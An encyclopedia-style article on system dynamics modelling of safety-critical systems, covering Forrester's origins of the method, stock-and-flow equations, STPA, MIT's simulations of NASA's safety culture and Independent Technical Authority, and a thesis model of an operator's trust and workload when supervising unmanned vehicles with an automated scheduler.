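# System dynamics models of safety-critical AI and autonomous systems

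## Stocks, flows, feedback and hazards

System dynamics is a method of simulating systems that change through accumulation, feedback and delay. The modeller identifies the quantities that build up and drain away, writes equations for what makes each one rise or fall, and has a computer calculate step by step how they change over time. Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), devised the method in the 1950s to explain swings in factory employment. Others have since applied it to public health, energy supply, city planning and safety-critical systems, which can kill people or do other serious damage when they fail.

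Many safety-critical systems now run on automation or AI. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2026) describes how operators once controlled physical processes directly by following set procedures, and now mostly supervise automated controllers. Supervision is harder mental work, and Leveson expects AI to make it harder still. Much of what can go wrong develops slowly. Alarms can pile up faster than staff can answer them, and people can come to trust a machine more than it deserves or lose the skill they would need to take over from it. Unanswered alarms, trust and skill all build up or decline over time, and system dynamics is a way to calculate those changes.

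Mechanical and aerospace engineers also use "system dynamics" to mean the physical motion of a machine, such as how a car's heading responds to the steering or how a drone pitches in a gust. A paper on the "system dynamics" of an autonomous vehicle may therefore contain equations of motion and nothing about operators, backlogs or trust. A literature search will return a mix of both kinds of paper, because both fields use differential equations and borrow from control engineering.

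### Origins

Forrester came to management from control engineering. During the Second World War he worked on servomechanisms, the feedback devices that steer radar antennae and gun mounts, and he later led the building of the Whirlwind digital computer and the computers for SAGE, North America's air-defence system. In 1956 he joined MIT's new management school, with a year free to decide what an engineer could usefully do there. Forrester recalls in *The beginning of system dynamics* that he found the answer by chance, in a conversation with people from General Electric. The company's household-appliance plants ran around the clock in some years, then laid off half their workforce within a few more years. Nobody was fully convinced by the obvious explanation, the business cycle. The System Dynamics Society's *Jay W. Forrester and the History of System Dynamics* places the plants in Kentucky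 and describes a three-year employment cycle.

Forrester found out how the company made its hiring and inventory decisions, then ruled columns in a notebook for inventories, employees and orders. From one week's figures and the company's policies, he could work out how many people the plants would hire the next week, then use the new figures to work out the week after. His calculations showed that the company's ordinary decision rules could make employment swing up and down even if incoming orders never changed.

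Forrester asked a programmer, Richard Bennett, to code the equations for an article. Bennett refused and instead wrote a compiler that would generate the code for any set of such equations. In 1959 Phyllis Fox and Alexander Pugh produced an improved version, DYNAMO, which remained the field's standard language for more than thirty years. Forrester's book *Industrial Dynamics* appeared in 1961, and Lane (2022), in *Fons et origo*, calls it the founding work of the field. Martinez-Moyano (2018), in *A Primer for System Dynamics Modeling and Simulation*, dates the name "system dynamics" to 1970, when "industrial dynamics" had become too narrow for the method's uses.

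Forrester joined the board of the Digital Equipment Corporation and, to guide his work there, built models of young technology firms. The models showed why so many of these firms stall or collapse after a period of growth. He says this work extended the method from physical variables such as inventory to leadership, goal-setting and an organisation's traditions. This extension matters for safety because it lets a model include variables such as "operator trust" or "pressure to meet the schedule", although these can't be counted directly as inventory can.

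### Stocks, flows and delays

A stock is a quantity that accumulates and persists, such as water in a bathtub, staff on a payroll or unanswered alarms. A flow is the rate at which a stock rises or falls. Martinez-Moyano distinguishes them by imagining that time has stopped, as in a photograph, so that only the stocks are visible. A photograph of a university would show how many students it has but not how many it admits in a year. Units also distinguish the two, because a flow always has the units of its stock divided by time. For example, if a stock is measured in alarms, its flows can be measured in alarms per hour.

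The mathematics is one equation, which Auping, d'Hont and colleagues (2024), in *The Delft Method for System Dynamics*, a university textbook, write as an integral:

S(t) = S(t₀) + ∫ (inflow − outflow) dt, taken from t₀ to t

In words, a stock equals its starting value plus everything that has flowed in since, minus everything that has flowed out. In most models the flows themselves depend on the stocks, and the equations soon become too tangled to solve with algebra. The computer therefore moves forward in small steps:

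new stock = old stock + (inflow − outflow) × time step

After each step, the simulation recalculates the flows from the new stocks and takes the next step. This is Euler's method, the oldest and simplest form of numerical integration, and essentially what Forrester did in the notebook.

Delays come in two main kinds. In a material delay, things take time to pass through. If new employees need ten months of training on average, the modeller can let a tenth of the trainees finish each month. Some then finish early and others late, which is usually more realistic than having everybody finish after exactly ten months. In an information delay, a belief takes time to catch up with the facts. The usual formula moves the belief by a fixed fraction of the remaining gap:

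change in belief per week = (actual value − believed value) / smoothing time

If a machine's error rate jumps from 2% to 12%, and its supervisor's perception of that rate has a smoothing time of ten weeks, the supervisor will believe the rate is 3% after one week and 3.9% after two. The supervisor will therefore run the machine on a badly outdated impression for a long time.

### Feedback loops

Feedback exists where a chain of causes leads back to its starting point. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change, as when more chickens lay more eggs, which hatch into more chickens. A balancing loop counteracts a change. For example, a thermostat turns the heating down when a room is warm. Modellers sketch loops in a causal loop diagram, which links variables with arrows and contains no equations. A plus sign on an arrow means that the two variables move in the same direction, and a minus sign means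 that they move in opposite directions. A loop with an odd number of minus signs is balancing, and any other loop is reinforcing.

Despite its name, a balancing loop with a delay in it can overshoot its goal, correct too far and overshoot again in the other direction. General Electric's trouble was broadly of this kind. Managers who hire because inventory is low see the extra output only later, and by then they may have hired too many people.

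A diagram also doesn't show which feedback loop will dominate when several compete, and intuition is a poor guide. Martinez-Moyano gives an example from a model of the jail system in Cook County, Illinois, run with made-up but plausible data. It took the model's equations to show that two policies that both look helpful have opposite effects. Raising the capacity to release inmates on bond by 20% increased the total number of people in the system from 3,200 to 3,783, because many of those released came back. Raising the capacity to support people after their release by 20% cut the total to 2,318.

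### A backlog of alarms

An example with invented numbers shows how a feedback loop can produce a hazard. Automated monitoring in a control room raises twelve alarms an hour, and the staff clear ten. The stock is the backlog of unanswered alarms. Starting from zero, it grows linearly by two an hour and reaches eight after four hours.

Now let the waiting alarms get in the way of the work. Staff have to scroll past them, silence them and check whether a new alarm merely repeats an old one. Say that each waiting alarm cuts the clearance rate by 0.2 an hour:

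clearance = 10 − 0.2 × backlog

growth of backlog = 12 − clearance = 2 + 0.2 × backlog

The backlog starts at zero, so it grows by 2 in the first hour. In the second hour it grows by 2 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.4 and reaches 4.4. The same calculation gives the backlog for each later hour.

| Hour | Backlog, steady clearance | Backlog, with the loop | Alarms cleared per hour, with the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
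| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 9.60 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.40 | 9.12 |
| 3 | 6 | 7.28 | 8.54 |
| 4 | 8 | 10.74 | 7.85 |

The backlog grows 1.2 times as much each hour as it did the hour before. A larger backlog lowers the clearance rate, and a lower clearance rate raises the backlog. Both links are negative, so the loop is reinforcing.

The monitoring in this room raises the alarms it should, twelve alarms still arrive every hour, and the staff work as hard as ever, so the acceleration comes entirely from the feedback loop. Safety engineers call this an emergent hazard, meaning that it arises from interactions between parts that may each be working as designed.

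The loop also changes what it takes to recover. Suppose that after four hours the alarms drop to nine an hour, below the staff's full capacity of ten. With steady clearance, the backlog of 8 shrinks by one an hour and is gone in eight hours. With the loop, staff who face 10.74 waiting alarms clear only 7.85 an hour, so the backlog keeps growing even though the surge is over. The tipping point is a backlog of five, at which clearance is exactly nine an hour. Staff can clear a smaller backlog unaided, but a larger one keeps growing unless they get help.

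Hourly steps are rather coarse because they hold the growth rate fixed for an hour while the true rate keeps climbing. Half-hour steps give a backlog of 11.44 after four hours, quarter-hour steps give 11.83, and the exact solution is 12.26. The hourly figures follow a curve of the right shape but are about an eighth too low. Auping and colleagues advise modellers to keep halving the time step and rerunning the model until two successive runs show no visible difference.

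### Why chains of events miss the loop

Safety engineers traditionally look for accidents with fault trees and event trees rather than system dynamics models. To draw a fault tree, the analyst puts the accident at the top, asks which events could directly cause it, and works down through AND and OR branches to basic failures such as a stuck valve. The analyst then assigns each basic failure a probability and combines these to estimate the probability of the accident. An event tree starts with an initial failure and works forward to its possible outcomes.

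According to the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), this kind of analysis works only if the components operate independently and behave the same alone as they do in the whole system. The analyst must also be able to examine their interactions in pairs, and there must be no feedback loops among them. Leveson and Thomas accept that these assumptions were true, or close enough, for the electromechanical equipment of earlier decades.

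The assumptions behind a fault tree do not hold in the alarm room. A fault tree could include "operator responds too late" as a basic event with a given probability, but that probability depends on the backlog, which in turn depends on how late the operators responded to earlier alarms. A fault tree cannot represent this loop. Teaching slides from MIT OpenCourseWare also criticize event-chain models in general, including fault trees, for ignoring feedback.

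Real accidents have followed this pattern, including the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, which Leveson re-examines. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst. But the catalyst's composition had changed over the years, and nobody had repeated the original test. The ethylbenzene reacted with it and produced gas. A high liquid level then triggered a protection system that closed the line to the flare to keep liquid out, which also trapped the gas. The operators had no display of how fast the temperature was rising. They thought the reactor was starting too slowly, so they added heat, which caused more reaction and more gas. On Leveson's reading, the safety features worked as designed until the pressure burst the vessel.

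This reactor had too few temperature sensors, which can fairly be called a failure of design. An analyst who only asks how each part might break will not find that kind of failure.

### STAMP and STPA

Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* introduced STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) as a replacement for older explanations of accidents. STAMP treats safety as a control problem. Somebody or something has to keep the system within limits, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor or a minimum distance between aircraft, and accidents result when that control is inadequate. Component failure is one of several ways control can break down.

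The building block of STAMP is a control loop. A controller, human or automatic, issues commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller uses the feedback to update its process model, which represents the state of the process (for a human, this is a mental model), and uses the model to choose commands. If the model is wrong, the controller will issue commands that suit the modelled state but not the actual one. The model can be wrong because feedback is false, missing or late. Managers and regulators are controllers too, so the same diagram can extend from a valve up to a government ministry.

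STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the hazard analysis that Leveson and colleagues built on this model. Leveson and Thomas divide it into four steps.

1. Define the purpose: which losses the analysis should prevent, and which hazards could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under bad enough outside conditions. A release of toxic gas is a hazard even on a day when the wind carries it out to sea.
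2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, with the commands and the feedback.
3. Identify the unsafe control actions, the commands that would create a hazard in some particular context.
4. Work out loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might issue an unsafe command, or why a safe one might have no effect.

In the third step, the analyst asks four questions about every command, which Leveson and Thomas illustrate with an airliner's automatic brakes. There is a hazard if the controller fails to brake on landing, brakes during a normal take-off, brakes too late after touchdown, or starts braking on time but stops too soon. The fourth step depends most on the analyst's imagination. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal procedure for it, partly because newcomers may get stuck there and partly so that reviewers can find gaps.

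Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison so far, STPA has found everything the older methods found, and more. Leveson is more cautious about the process industry, where there are few rigorous comparisons with HAZOP, the standard method. In a HAZOP study, a team goes through a plant asking what would follow from each deviation, such as "no flow". The comparison Leveson rates highest concerns a fertiliser plant that had had a hydrogen fire. Before the plant opened, a HAZOP team had recommended 436 actions, none of which covered the valve logic that contributed to the fire. An STPA team less than half the size, with no knowledge of the incident, identified the causes. The result is striking, but it comes from one plant and one incident, and Leveson, who reported it, invented STPA.

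STPA does handle feedback, so an analyst who applied it to the alarm room could well find the problem. The unsafe control action would be "staff clear an alarm too late", and one scenario behind it would be that waiting alarms slow the staff down. But the analysis would not show how events unfold over time. STPA is a worst-case method that identifies what could happen, without the timing. In the airliner example, the entry for late braking reads "too late (>TBD seconds)", and the number has to come from somewhere else.

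In the alarm room, a simulation can show how much time is left to act. Suppose no alarm can safely wait more than an hour. The waiting time is roughly the backlog divided by the clearance rate. If clearance stays steady, the wait reaches one hour at the fifth hour, but with the feedback loop it does so soon after the third. Analysts can use STPA to identify the loop as a concern and the stock equation to calculate the time left. Some researchers have combined the two methods by translating STPA results into stocks and flows, as one team did for a hospital's oxygen supply.

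### Checking a model

A simulation will produce a smooth curve from bad assumptions as readily as from good ones. Modellers first verify a model, which means checking that the computer is solving the intended equations, with consistent units and a small enough time step. They then validate it. Validation means building justified confidence that the model is good enough for a stated purpose, and no single test settles the matter. Auping and colleagues require a model to produce "the right output behaviour for the right reasons". The main checks are these:

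- In a structure test, the modeller compares the model's variables and causal links with what people who know the real system say about it.
- An extreme-conditions test consists of setting inputs to zero or to enormous values and seeing whether the results still make sense.
- Fit to past data is the degree to which the model's output matches what has already happened, often after calibration, the setting of parameters so that output and data agree.
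- Prediction of new data is the same comparison with observations that the modeller did not use in building or calibrating the model.
- Sensitivity analysis means varying the assumptions to see whether the conclusions change.

The alarm model currently fails the extreme-conditions test. At a backlog of 50, the staff clear no alarms, which is barely plausible. At 60, the formula gives a clearance rate of minus two an hour, which would mean the staff were adding alarms. The modeller has to set a minimum rate of zero. The flaw matters even if the backlog never reaches 60, because a formula that gives absurd results at the extremes may also distort results in the normal range.

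Martinez-Moyano calls fit to past data a weak test that many people take for powerful proof. With enough adjustable parameters, a modeller can match almost any curve, and short records make the problem worse. After two hours, the alarm model gives a backlog of 4 without the loop and 4.4 with it, a difference that noise would hide in any real alarm log. By the fourth hour, the backlogs are 8 and 10.74. Calibrating both versions on the first two hours and comparing their predictions with data from the next two would therefore be a much stronger test than checking fit alone. Even so, Auping and colleagues look for the right pattern, such as accelerating growth or a swing of roughly the right length, and for the conditions that produce it. They do not expect exact future values from such models.

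Sensitivity analysis shows which numbers are worth measuring. Changing the strength of the loop by 10% in either direction keeps the four-hour backlog between 10.4 and 11.0, but changing the staff's basic clearance rate by 10%, to nine or eleven an hour, moves the backlog to 16.1 or 5.4 respectively. Removing the loop changes the kind of behaviour, turning the curve into a straight line. Auping and colleagues use a separate term, policy sensitivity, for cases where a plausible change in the assumptions reverses the effect of a proposed remedy. This is the first result to look for when using a model to make a safety decision.

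## NASA's human spaceflight programme and the erosion of safety effort

The system in this case is an organisation, the part of NASA that flew astronauts on the Space Shuttle. After the shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry in February 2003, killing its crew of seven, Leveson and others at MIT set out to simulate how NASA made decisions about safety. Their work brought system dynamics into STAMP-based safety engineering. STAMP's control-structure diagrams are static, but the controls in a real organisation can weaken over the years, so Leveson (2003) proposed adding system dynamics models to simulate such changes. Dulac's 2007 doctoral thesis, *A framework for dynamic safety and risk management modeling*, presents this combination as its main contribution.

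The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) found only the remains of a once robust safety programme at NASA. The board had expected a vigorous safety organisation, and the agency's first briefings had described one in which any employee could stop an operation at a hint of trouble. NASA had strengthened its controls after losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986, but then let them decay a second time.

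### How success can erode safety effort

*Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA's Safety Culture* (Leveson, Barrett and colleagues, 2005) begins with a small causal loop diagram. Outside pressure to fly led NASA's managers to launch more often. Meeting the launch target raised expectations, which increased the pressure. The team named this reinforcing loop "pushing the limit".

This loop cannot run forever, because it sits inside a larger balancing loop. Budget cuts and schedule pressure lower the priority of safety work, and the shuttle becomes less safe. Eventually an accident ends the run of success and lowers expectations, and only then does the launch rate come under control.

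Complacency creates another balancing loop. When safety staff find and fix problems, people conclude that the shuttle is safe, and managers put less effort into looking for new problems. *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Dulac, Owens and colleagues, 2007) adds that safety work delays launches, which gives managers under pressure another reason to cut it.

Years may pass before a cut in safety effort leads to an accident. Each safe landing in that time makes the cut seem harmless, so managers feel able to cut again.

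In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) turned the diagram into equations and found that risk oscillated, rising unnoticed as safety effort fell. They concluded that NASA should examine safety most carefully when the programme looks most successful.

### The full model

The team then built a much larger model, with hundreds of variables and dozens of loops, and split it into nine submodels, each small enough for a NASA manager to follow. Leveson and colleagues had also hoped to analyse NASA's control structure, but they judged it "too much of a mess to provide a useful model for analysis" and put most of their effort into the simulation.

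| Submodel | What it calculates | Main influences |
|---|---|---|
| Launch rate | How often the shuttle flies | Managers' expectations, backlog of flights, safety delays |
| Perceived success | How well senior managers think the programme is doing | Successful launches, accidents |
| Resource allocation | Safety's share of the budget | Expectations, schedule pressure, past safety record |
| Safety status | Standing of the safety organisation | Management priority, authority, rewards |
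| Knowledge, skills and staffing | Number and experience of safety staff | Funding, hiring, retirement, contracting |
| Safety effort and efficacy | How well staff find and reduce hazards | Resources, skill, motivation, lessons learned |
| Incident learning | What becomes of each safety problem | Reporting, investigation, schedule pressure |
| Ageing and maintenance | The shuttle's effective age | Launch rate, maintenance, upgrades |
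| Technical risk | Actual risk in the system | Effective age, inspections, hazard analysis, kind of repair |

If the shuttle flies for several years without an accident, perceived success rises, so safety gets lower priority and less money. The safety organisation also loses standing, and good engineers become harder to recruit. A weaker safety staff finds fewer hazards and has less authority to delay a launch. The shuttle therefore flies more often, which ages it faster. As long as nothing goes wrong, the more frequent flights also add to the perceived success.

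Schedule pressure also changes what NASA does about the problems it finds. Staff may fail to report a problem or decide not to investigate it. If they do investigate, they may take no action, treat the symptom, correct the underlying cause, or have their proposal rejected and start again. Pressure makes them more likely to treat the symptom. In the model, treating a symptom has almost no effect on technical risk, but it lets the shuttle keep flying.

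### Perceived risk and actual risk

In the model, technical risk represents the actual danger, which nobody in the simulated organisation can see. Senior managers judge safety by the record of launches and accidents. They count a launch with an undetected fault as a success, so their confidence can grow while technical risk rises.

Engineers and technical workers judge risk by the problems that people report and deal with, and their perception catches up only after a delay. People who think the system is risky report more problems, and more reports make it look riskier. This loop can also run in reverse. If staff fear blame or see their reports ignored, they report less, and the system looks safer than it is.

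Leveson and colleagues ran the model for 1,000 simulated months. That is more than eighty years, whereas the real shuttle flew for thirty, so the results are more useful for showing patterns than for forecasting. After each simulated accident, NASA briefly became more concerned with safety than with performance, and put more effort into correcting underlying causes. Both effects faded once the shuttle was flying again. Technical risk fell slightly, then began rising again as the fleet aged and managers deferred maintenance.

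### Policies tried in the simulation

In one set of runs, the team used this model to compare three ways NASA could respond to accidents: fixing only symptoms, only underlying causes, or some of both. Risk rose quickly when NASA fixed only symptoms. Fixing some of both did worse than concentrating on causes, because the model assumes a fixed budget, so money spent on symptoms cannot be spent on causes.

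Another set varied how much work NASA gave to contractors. More contracting had little effect on risk until NASA no longer had enough experienced staff to oversee the contractors and integrate their work. Beyond that tipping point, risk rose steeply.

The remaining policy was an Independent Technical Authority (ITA), a body of senior engineers with power over technical requirements and no responsibility for budgets or launch dates. CAIB had recommended one. The simulated ITA lowered risk, although ageing and complacency still raised it over time. But Leveson and colleagues had assumed that an ITA would bring respected leaders, more authority, reporting without fear and unbiased reviews. The run therefore shows the effect of those benefits in the model, but doesn't test whether a real ITA would deliver them.

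### The study of the Independent Technical Authority

NASA's Office of the Chief Engineer saw these results and asked the team to analyse the risks in its own plan for an ITA. In that plan, "technical warrant holders" would set and approve the technical requirements for particular systems, with help from "trusted agents" who also worked on NASA projects.

The study, finished in 2005, began with an STPA. The hazard it examined was poor engineering and management decision-making that leads to an accident. The analysts asked how the ITA might approve unsafe decisions, block safe ones, take too long, or make good decisions that had no effect. They applied these questions to each part of the organisation and listed 250 risks. For example, outside pressure might gradually weaken the Chief Engineer's safety standards. About three-quarters of the risks corresponded to variables in the simulation,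 so the team could rank those risks by how strongly the variables responded to changes in the assumptions.

They replaced the safety-status submodel with one of the ITA and ran the simulation 200 times, each time varying the ITA's parameters at random by up to 30% either way. Two patterns emerged:

- In more than 75% of runs, the ITA quickly became effective, lost some ground to complacency and then held steady, keeping risk low for decades.
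- In the other runs, it rose and then collapsed. With too few resources or too little support, it lost credibility, and accidents became frequent. These brought more money for safety, but by then the ITA had too little influence to use it well. Overwhelmed staff issued waivers, which are permissions to fly with a technical requirement unmet.

The 75% figure depends on the starting values and ranges that the modellers chose, so it is not NASA's chance of success. The more useful result is that modest differences in support can separate lasting success from collapse. A serious incident occurs around month 850 even in a successful run. Dulac and colleagues attributed it to ageing in the 2005 paper, but wrote in their 2007 report that the team had injected an incident near the end of the simulations. Its timing therefore doesn't show how long an ITA would keep NASA safe.

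### Warning signs and recommendations

The team also looked for measurements that would warn NASA before risk became severe. In the simulation, the growing number of waivers became noticeable only after risk had started to rise rapidly. The number of incidents under investigation responded sooner, rising at the same time as risk rather than before it.

A rise in that number can also make the problem worse, like the backlog in the alarm room. At first, ITA staff respond to more incidents by investigating faster, which is a balancing loop. As the work mounts, they cut corners and their corrections become less effective. Eventually they are overloaded, each investigation takes longer, and the loop becomes reinforcing. Dulac and colleagues suggested spreading technical decisions among more people to avoid this bottleneck. They also warned that the count could be misleadingly low if warrant holders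 never heard about problems.

Their preferred early warning sign was the health of the ITA. Nobody can measure its credibility directly, so they proposed tracking its staff turnover, job applications and ability to recruit the best engineers. Employees tend to know which posts carry prestige, and good candidates might stop applying well before accidents increase.

The analysis also exposed a gap in the ITA's independence. Warrant holders had separate budgets and managers, but trusted agents were still under schedule pressure from their projects, and much of the safety analysis that warrant holders relied on came from people outside the ITA. Schedule pressure could therefore distort the information warrant holders used to make decisions, even if they were free of that pressure themselves.

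In June 2005, the team gave NASA a list of proposed changes to the ITA's policies and structure, along with indicators to monitor. NASA then commissioned a further study from the team, which suggests that officials found the work useful. But in its 2007 account, the team names no change that NASA made to the ITA as a result, so it is unclear whether anyone used the model to make a decision. Its influence would also be hard to trace because NASA was reorganising so quickly that the model of its March 2005 plan soon needed updating.

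A safety panel still stresses the need for strong, independent technical authority at NASA, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026). However, CAIB had called for an ITA before the MIT study, so the idea's persistence is not evidence that NASA followed the MIT team's advice.

### What the equations rest on

The graphs plot technical risk on a scale of "risk units" from zero to one. No instrument measures risk units, complacency or the status of a safety organisation, so the modellers had to decide how strongly each affects the others. They did this largely with lookup tables, which are curves that specify how much one variable changes for a given change in another. The variable diagrams that Leveson and colleagues published contain more than thirty of these tables, including one that sets how far perceived success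 lowers the priority managers give to safety.

The team drew on Leveson's long experience with NASA, interviews with current and former employees, and reports on Challenger, Columbia and several failed or troubled uncrewed missions. Experts reviewed the submodels, and the team tested each one separately, cutting its feedback loops to see whether it behaved sensibly. For instance, the share of resources going to safety should stay constant without budget or schedule pressure.

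These checks can catch faulty logic, but they mostly compare the model with what experts already believe. Accident reports helped shape the loops, so the simulation's match with the erosion described in those reports is weak evidence that the loops are right. The 200 runs don't show whether they are right either, because the runs varied the ITA's parameters but not the model's structure.

Mohaghegh-Ahmadabadi (2007) argues in *On the Theoretical Foundations and Principles of Organizational Safety Risk Analysis* that, unless modellers have principles grounded in theory and empirical studies, there is little basis for preferring one model to another. The objection applies to models of this kind generally and does not single out MIT's. In NASA's case, another team could draw different curves, consult different experts and obtain an equally plausible history.

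Leveson and colleagues describe their work as risk analysis, which tries to understand what makes risk rise and fall, rather than a calculation of how likely an accident is. The model is easier to defend on that narrower claim, although comparing policies still depends on the curves. Some of its results are also testable, since NASA can count waivers and open investigations and could check which rose first before past incidents. Dulac and colleagues acknowledged in 2005 that the indicators still needed evaluation on the real system.

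### A second model, with more data

The further study, for the NASA directorate developing new spacecraft for the Moon and Mars, was better grounded in evidence. The team interviewed 44 NASA employees and took staffing and budget figures from public records. In 38 of the 41 interviews, employees reviewed part of the model, and their comments led to changes in its structure and equations. Where experts disagreed, the team varied the disputed assumption to see whether it affected the results.

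Dulac, Owens and colleagues, in *A Hybrid Approach to the Creation of Dynamic Risk Management Models*, describe how this version calculates schedule pressure:

pressure = K × (planned fraction of work done − actual fraction done)

K is how strongly managers react when work falls behind schedule. If the plan calls for 50% of the work to be done and engineers have finished 45%, the pressure is 0.05 when K is 1 and 0.5 when K is 10. A similar formula gives the pressure to finish safety analyses in time for designers to use them.

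Raising K for schedule pressure from 0 to 10 changed the completion date by less than 2% and had little effect on cost, but made the finished system much less safe. Pressure speeds up work at first, but then causes burnout and mistakes that engineers have to correct, and it draws effort away from safety analysis. Giving safety high priority improved safety and reduced cost, because early analyses avoided later redesign. High schedule pressure with low safety priority could also look cheap, but only because it delivered an unsafe system sooner.

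The staffing and budget data made those parts of the model more credible, but its measure of final safety still depended on expert judgement. Nobody could later check that measure against a crewed spacecraft in service, because the US government cancelled the Constellation programme in 2010, before it had flown any astronauts.

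## One operator supervising several unmanned vehicles: the model

*Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, 2013), a doctoral thesis at MIT, uses system dynamics to simulate one person supervising several unmanned vehicles for twenty minutes, whereas the NASA models simulate an organisation over years. The operator has help from an automated scheduler, software that decides which jobs the vehicles should do and when. The model, called Collaborative Human-Automation Scheduling (CHAS), calculates how the operator's trust, workload and interventions change during a mission, and how much ground the vehicles search as a result.

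### The task

Clare built CHAS around an existing simulator, OPS-USERS, which gives the operator four vehicles: a fixed-wing drone, a rotary-wing drone, an unmanned boat and an armed drone. The first three search an area for moving targets. When they find one, the operator looks at it, labels it hostile, friendly or unknown, and gives it a priority. The vehicles then track hostile targets until the operator approves a missile launch from the armed drone. A command centre keeps sending the operator chat messages, some of which change the rules of engagement or need an answer.

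The scheduler proposes a list of tasks, the operator approves it, and the vehicles divide the tasks among themselves. No new plan takes effect without the operator's approval, but the operator cannot steer individual vehicles or switch the scheduler off.

In CHAS, the operator can intervene by creating a search task, which marks a place on the map for the vehicles to search, or by replanning, which means asking the scheduler for a new schedule and deciding whether to accept it. The simulator also lets operators force a task into the schedule or change the scheduler's priorities, but Clare dropped these from the model because how often operators used them did not differ significantly between successful and unsuccessful missions.

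### Why the scheduler needs help

Engineers call such schedulers brittle. They account only for the quantities, goals and constraints that their designers included, so they may respond badly to a change in the weather, a broken vehicle or a new objective. Even without surprises, there are usually too many possible schedules for the software to find the best one in a few seconds, so it produces a reasonable one instead. Clare quotes a 2011 warning from the US Department of Defense that algorithms may "fail, and fail badly" in situations for which nobody programmed them.

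OPS-USERS had a less dramatic weakness. Its vehicles used a local search rule with a short look-ahead, so they could neglect distant parts of the map. An operator who noticed an unsearched area could send them there.

To see how the vehicles would do without this guidance, Clare ran a mission with an "obedient" operator, who accepted every proposed schedule and created no search tasks. The vehicles covered 56.2% of the area in twenty minutes. In an earlier experiment, 30 people each completed two missions of the same kind, averaging 61.7% coverage. The best group, 11 of the 60 missions, averaged 76.6%.

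Operators in that best group created more search tasks, replanned more often and spent less time on each new plan than those in the worst group, which had 26 missions. They were also less satisfied with the scheduler's plans. Clare attributed this to good operators recognising the scheduler's limits early and trusting it accordingly. CHAS turns this explanation into equations, in five modules that the computer recalculates every eighth of a second.

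### System performance and the operator's view of it

The system performance module divides the map into 4,150 equal cells and keeps two stocks, searched and unsearched cells. One flow connects them:

cells newly searched per second = (unsearched cells / 4,150) × (2.9 + operator's contribution)

The 2.9 is the vehicles' search speed, in cells per second, when the operator adds nothing. The fraction lowers that speed as the map fills up, because the vehicles spend more time revisiting cells they have already searched. With no contribution from the operator, the formula gives 57% coverage after twenty minutes. That is close to the obedient operator's result, but Clare chose 2.9 to fit that mission, so the match doesn't test the formula.

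The operator's contribution can be negative. People can direct vehicles to the wrong places as well as the right ones.

The perception module calculates how well the operator thinks the search is going. The operator perceives changes in the search rate with an information delay of 150 seconds, which Clare splits into three smoothing stages of 50 seconds each. As a result, a sudden change hardly registers at first, and a brief one may not register at all. A busy operator who switches poorly between tasks would have a longer delay.

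The operator also has an expected search rate, which is another stock. It moves towards the perceived rate with a smoothing time of 190 seconds. What matters for trust is the difference between the two:

performance gap = (expected rate − perceived rate) / expected rate

A positive gap means the vehicles seem to be doing worse than they should. Two operators who see the same search rate can therefore judge the scheduler quite differently if they started with different expectations.

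### Trust as a stock

The trust module first converts the gap into a perceived capability of the automation, between 0 and 100%, using an S-shaped curve:

perceived capability = 1 / (1 + e^(12 × (gap − 0.13)))

Perceived capability is 83% when there is no gap, 50% when the gap is 13%, and about 12% when it reaches 30%. Clare chose a steep curve because earlier research suggested that trust drops quickly once the automation's reliability falls below a certain level.

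Trust then moves towards perceived capability:

change in trust per second = (perceived capability − trust) / 410

Wang and Kosowski (2019), in *Modelling Human Attributes in Autonomous Systems Operations*, a report for Australia's defence department, describe this model's trust variable as a stock measured from 0 to 100%. Treating trust as a stock makes it change gradually, consistent with earlier experiments showing that one error need not destroy trust immediately and that trust can recover slowly after a severe failure. The smoothing time is 410 seconds, a third of the mission, so an operator may still be acting on trust formed under conditions that no longer hold.

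Clare estimated these delays indirectly, by having software adjust them, along with starting trust and starting expectations, until the simulated search, workload and interventions resembled those in the experiment. The fitted starting trust was 88% for the average operator. For the best group it was 26%, with a much shorter trust delay of 60 seconds, and for the worst group it was 91%, with a delay of 445 seconds. These values agree with Clare's explanation of why some operators did better, though other combinations of values might have fitted about as well.

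It is safer to read the fitted expectations as settings that make the curves fit than as what the operators believed. In the fit to all missions, the average operator starts out expecting 9.8 cells a second, about twice the highest rate the model can produce. That is also well above the fitted values for the best and worst groups, which are 6.25 and 4.

### Interventions and workload

In the interventions module, operators with less trust create more search tasks:

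search tasks per two minutes = 1.9 + 6.1 / (1 + e^(8 × (trust − 0.25)))

This is another S-shaped curve, steepest at a trust of 25% and nearly flat above 70%, so a very trusting operator can lose a good deal of trust without behaving much differently. Each search task adds 1.1 replans, because the vehicles do not act on a new task until the operator has approved a schedule that includes it.

A further curve gives the effect of the search tasks, in cells per second:

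effect of search tasks = −1 + 3 / (1 + e^(−2.4 × (search tasks − 2.85)))

The effect is limited to between −1 and 2. It is zero when operators create about 2.6 search tasks per two minutes, and operators who create fewer make the vehicles slower than they would be if the effect were zero.

The workload module adds up the share of time for which the operator is busy. Creating a search task takes 2.8 seconds and considering a new schedule takes 6.5, so over each two-minute interval:

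workload = (2.8 × search tasks + 6.5 × replans) / 120 + other duties

The operator's other duties are identifying targets, approving launches and dealing with messages. Their share of the operator's time falls steadily from 30% at the start to 6% at the end, because most identifications and messages come early. The model caps the operator's total busy time at 100%.

Workload affects the search through an overload factor:

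operator's contribution = effect of search tasks × overload factor

The factor stays close to 1 until workload reaches 70%, then drops to 0.7 at 80%, 0.1 at 90% and zero at 100%. Clare took the 70% threshold from earlier studies of people supervising automation. Clare acknowledges that the workload measure is crude, because it counts every busy second as equally demanding and treats watching the screen as no effort.

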